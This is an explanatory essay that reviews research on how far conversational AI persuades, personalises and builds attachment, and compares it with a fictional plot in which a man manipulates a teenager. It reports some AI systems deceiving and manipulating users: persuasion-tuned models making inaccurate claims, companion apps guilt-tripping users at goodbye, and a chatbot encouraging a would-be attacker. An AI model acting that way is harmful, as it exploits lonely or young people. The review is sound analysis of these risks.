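In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of nineteen language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. With the average set-up, ratings moved 9.4 points further than in a control group. For one model, GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

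Facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts, were the most persuasive. Models told to supply plenty of information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than either.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Ethan needs far fewer falsehoods. He tells Foster that there are terrorists at her school, and most of what follows depends on that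 lie.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI and people were in 18,978 typed conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to research them. The best performers could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
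|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won largely by writing more. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to type 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Ethan talks to Foster out loud, and 294 words take about two minutes to say, so software in his place would probably lose much of this advantage. It might then be only as persuasive as a champion debater, but that should still be enough to persuade an unhappy teenager like Foster.

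The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later. The fading would matter little for Ethan, who can talk to Foster again the next morning. A more serious limit is that the participants were discussing public policy with a stranger, whereas Ethan has to change Foster's mind about her own mother. Nobody has measured how much nine minutes of chat would change a belief like that.

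The participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to how much of the persuader's information was wrong.

### Using personal data

Foster gives away her life data on her first support call. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a few personal details help a debater persuade someone in a short online debate. Participants debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. People's feelings about the topics ranged from mild to strong.

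In a study of 900 participants, GPT-4 given personal details about the person it was debating beat human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Debating it instead of a human raised people's odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward by 81%, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%.

That result compares an AI that had the data with humans who didn't, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported that GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21%, which could have been chance. Human opponents got no detectable benefit from having the data.

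The *Levers* experiments are probably the better guide to how much tailoring improves an argument, because they tested the same models with and without information about the participant. Some models were given the person's opinion and reasons for it, and others were also trained on data that included nine facts about people's backgrounds and politics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and that no method added more than one point.

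Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, and messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also describes earlier findings on tailored messages as mixed. It studies chatbots that secretly adapt to users' bodily signals, which is close to what Ethan could do, since the Dex may be able to read Foster's vital signs.

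But these experiments mostly test whether data improves the wording of an argument, while Ethan can use it to see when Foster is miserable and speak to her then. His employers could also use data to choose her in the first place, whereas the researchers took whoever signed up. A small effect of personalisation in a nine-minute policy debate doesn't rule out a large one when somebody uses data to choose the victim and the moment.

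### Becoming a confidant

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, but the number who treat one as a friend depends heavily on how the question is asked. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Of the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed it "a lot", which doesn't suggest that many of them resemble Foster.

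According to Courthouse News, a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers in the autumn of 2025 found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of the 5,500 students in a newer survey used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. This higher figure includes anyone who turns to a chatbot when stressed or overwhelmed. In an earlier preview of the data, the Jed Foundation, the mental health charity behind the survey, put companionship alone at just over one in ten.

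Young people who confide in chatbots can sound a lot like Foster. In another survey, of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those users, 65% said they turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks many young people ask for mental health advice without their parents or any other adult knowing.

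A friendly manner can help a chatbot win a child's trust. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two transcripts of a chatbot helping a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings. More of the children preferred the warm version, and overall they rated it more trustworthy but about equally helpful. Those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. The children only read transcripts, so the study shows which manner appeals to lonely children but not how months of conversation would affect them.

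The trials of longer use are on adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

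Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behaviour more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted one model's inner workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship, and assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with the colder ones, and increased their reliance on the chatbot and willingness to share personal information by 2 to 3 points. Moderately warm versions created the most attachment. People found the warm versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points to 4, and a month of chatting brought no measurable benefit to mental or social health.

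People were growing more attached to something they enjoyed less. Foster never gets tired of Ethan, but the episode lasts only fifty minutes.

Some evidence also suggests that AI companions are not especially addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which people either talked to the companion app Replika or played word games. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming in a trial of this kind with 183 people.

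Some companion apps do manipulate their users, though crudely. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user and say goodbye 1,200 times across six popular apps. In 37% of cases, the companion responded with guilt, a teasing secret or some other tactic to stop the user leaving. One example in the paper is "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased people's activity in the chat after saying goodbye by up to fourteen times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, but the tactics also made them feel manipulated and more likely to quit the app. Ethan manipulates Foster more skilfully, by giving her a job that makes her feel needed.

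### From talk to action

Researchers have shown that chatbots can persuade people to take harmless actions as well as change their beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to have a short conversation with an AI model. The model discussed real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or a neutral topic with the control group. The persuasive conversations increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the experiments with canvassers, AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professionals from a firm that had fundraised for the charity, although participants were donating from a £1 bonus.

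Facts worked best for changing opinions but were the least effective way to get signatures. All eight strategies worked, including "commitment escalation", which resembles how Ethan leads Foster from watching Kaveh to staging an attack. The conversations mostly worked on people who already supported the cause. Ethan is also asking a supporter to do more, because Foster is already hunting terrorists by the time he mentions a bomb.

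However, signing a petition takes almost no effort and carries little risk, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to riskier behaviour. The evidence on dangerous acts comes from court cases, which are a poor guide to how often conversations with an AI lead to such acts. They involve people who acted, and leave out the thousands who had similar conversations and did nothing dangerous.

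In the best-known case, nineteen-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody. The court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion he had created on Replika, and that its replies had encouraged him. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that he had been having homicidal thoughts and acting on them before then. The court was deciding only Chail's sentence, and did not rule that the chatbot had caused the attack or that its maker was liable.

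Chail already had a plan when he told the chatbot about it, whereas Ethan proposes the plan to Foster. A companion that agrees with everything is dangerous because it can make a bad idea feel better, but that isn't the same as recruiting someone.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separately but coordinated, with the same lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of "pretending to be their fake friend". The states say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent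 attacks.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards. The states have not yet proved their claims. If they do, the case will resemble Ethan's methods more closely than Chail's did, because the friendliness would be part of a deliberate design.

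### One man, many conversations

Ethan looks after one girl, Foster. Software could hold the same conversation with a million people at once, so it could be much less skilled than Ethan and still succeed. If it failed with 9,999 out of 10,000 lonely teenagers, it would still have found one like Foster. But any of the others might show the messages to a parent or a journalist, and the plot depends on secrecy. A competent agency would therefore probably use software to find and befriend a small number of promising targets.

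Reaching those targets is hard outside fiction. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to talk, and they note that such long conversations are difficult to arrange otherwise. Odin's government has solved that problem by putting a voice in every ear. Safeguards on the leading chatbots might also get in the way, but a government could use a small, freely available model without OpenAI's permission. Hackenburg and colleagues showed in 2025 that such a model could be made as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by using a second model to pick its most convincing replies.

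Software would have one clear disadvantage in that it could not turn up in person, as Ethan eventually can after Foster comes to doubt that he exists. This may matter less than it seems, since research so far has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

The other big difference is that Odin and Ethan plan what to do to Foster, while nobody planned what happened to Chail. Kirk and colleagues suggest that such harm can arise by accident, because models trained on what people like in brief conversations may learn to exploit the need for companionship. A company that wants users to keep talking can then harm them without meaning to. The manipulative goodbyes fall somewhere between planned and accidental harm, because the apps' owners make money when people stay.

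Accidental harm is less frightening than a conspiracy in one respect, because a company that discovers it has reason to fix it. But it can be harder to notice, because when a chatbot drifts into encouraging someone, there is nobody like Ethan who knows he is lying and could confess. The accidents and experiments suggest that the parts of Ethan's job can be automated, and a person with bad intentions could combine them. Nobody has shown a single system doing all of them over weeks, up to a serious crime.

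### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited two forms of manipulation since February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's judgement, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The other covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

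The Act's preamble says that a company need not have intended the harm, so the bans can cover some accidental harm as well as deliberate harm. An app that makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye may still be allowed, because a few wasted minutes are hardly significant harm. Foster's age would help her case fall under the second ban, and taking a bomb to school would easily count as significant harm.

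Ethan might escape both bans because they concern AI systems, and he is a man speaking into a microphone. A Dex that used AI to tell him when Foster was vulnerable might be covered. However, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and Odin would surely describe this one that way. Ordinary criminal law would work better if anyone in the East were willing to enforce it against the government.

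America has no general federal ban of this kind, and the eight states are relying on consumer protection law. Some states have passed narrower rules. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human. Foster would not have received this reminder, because Ethan is human.
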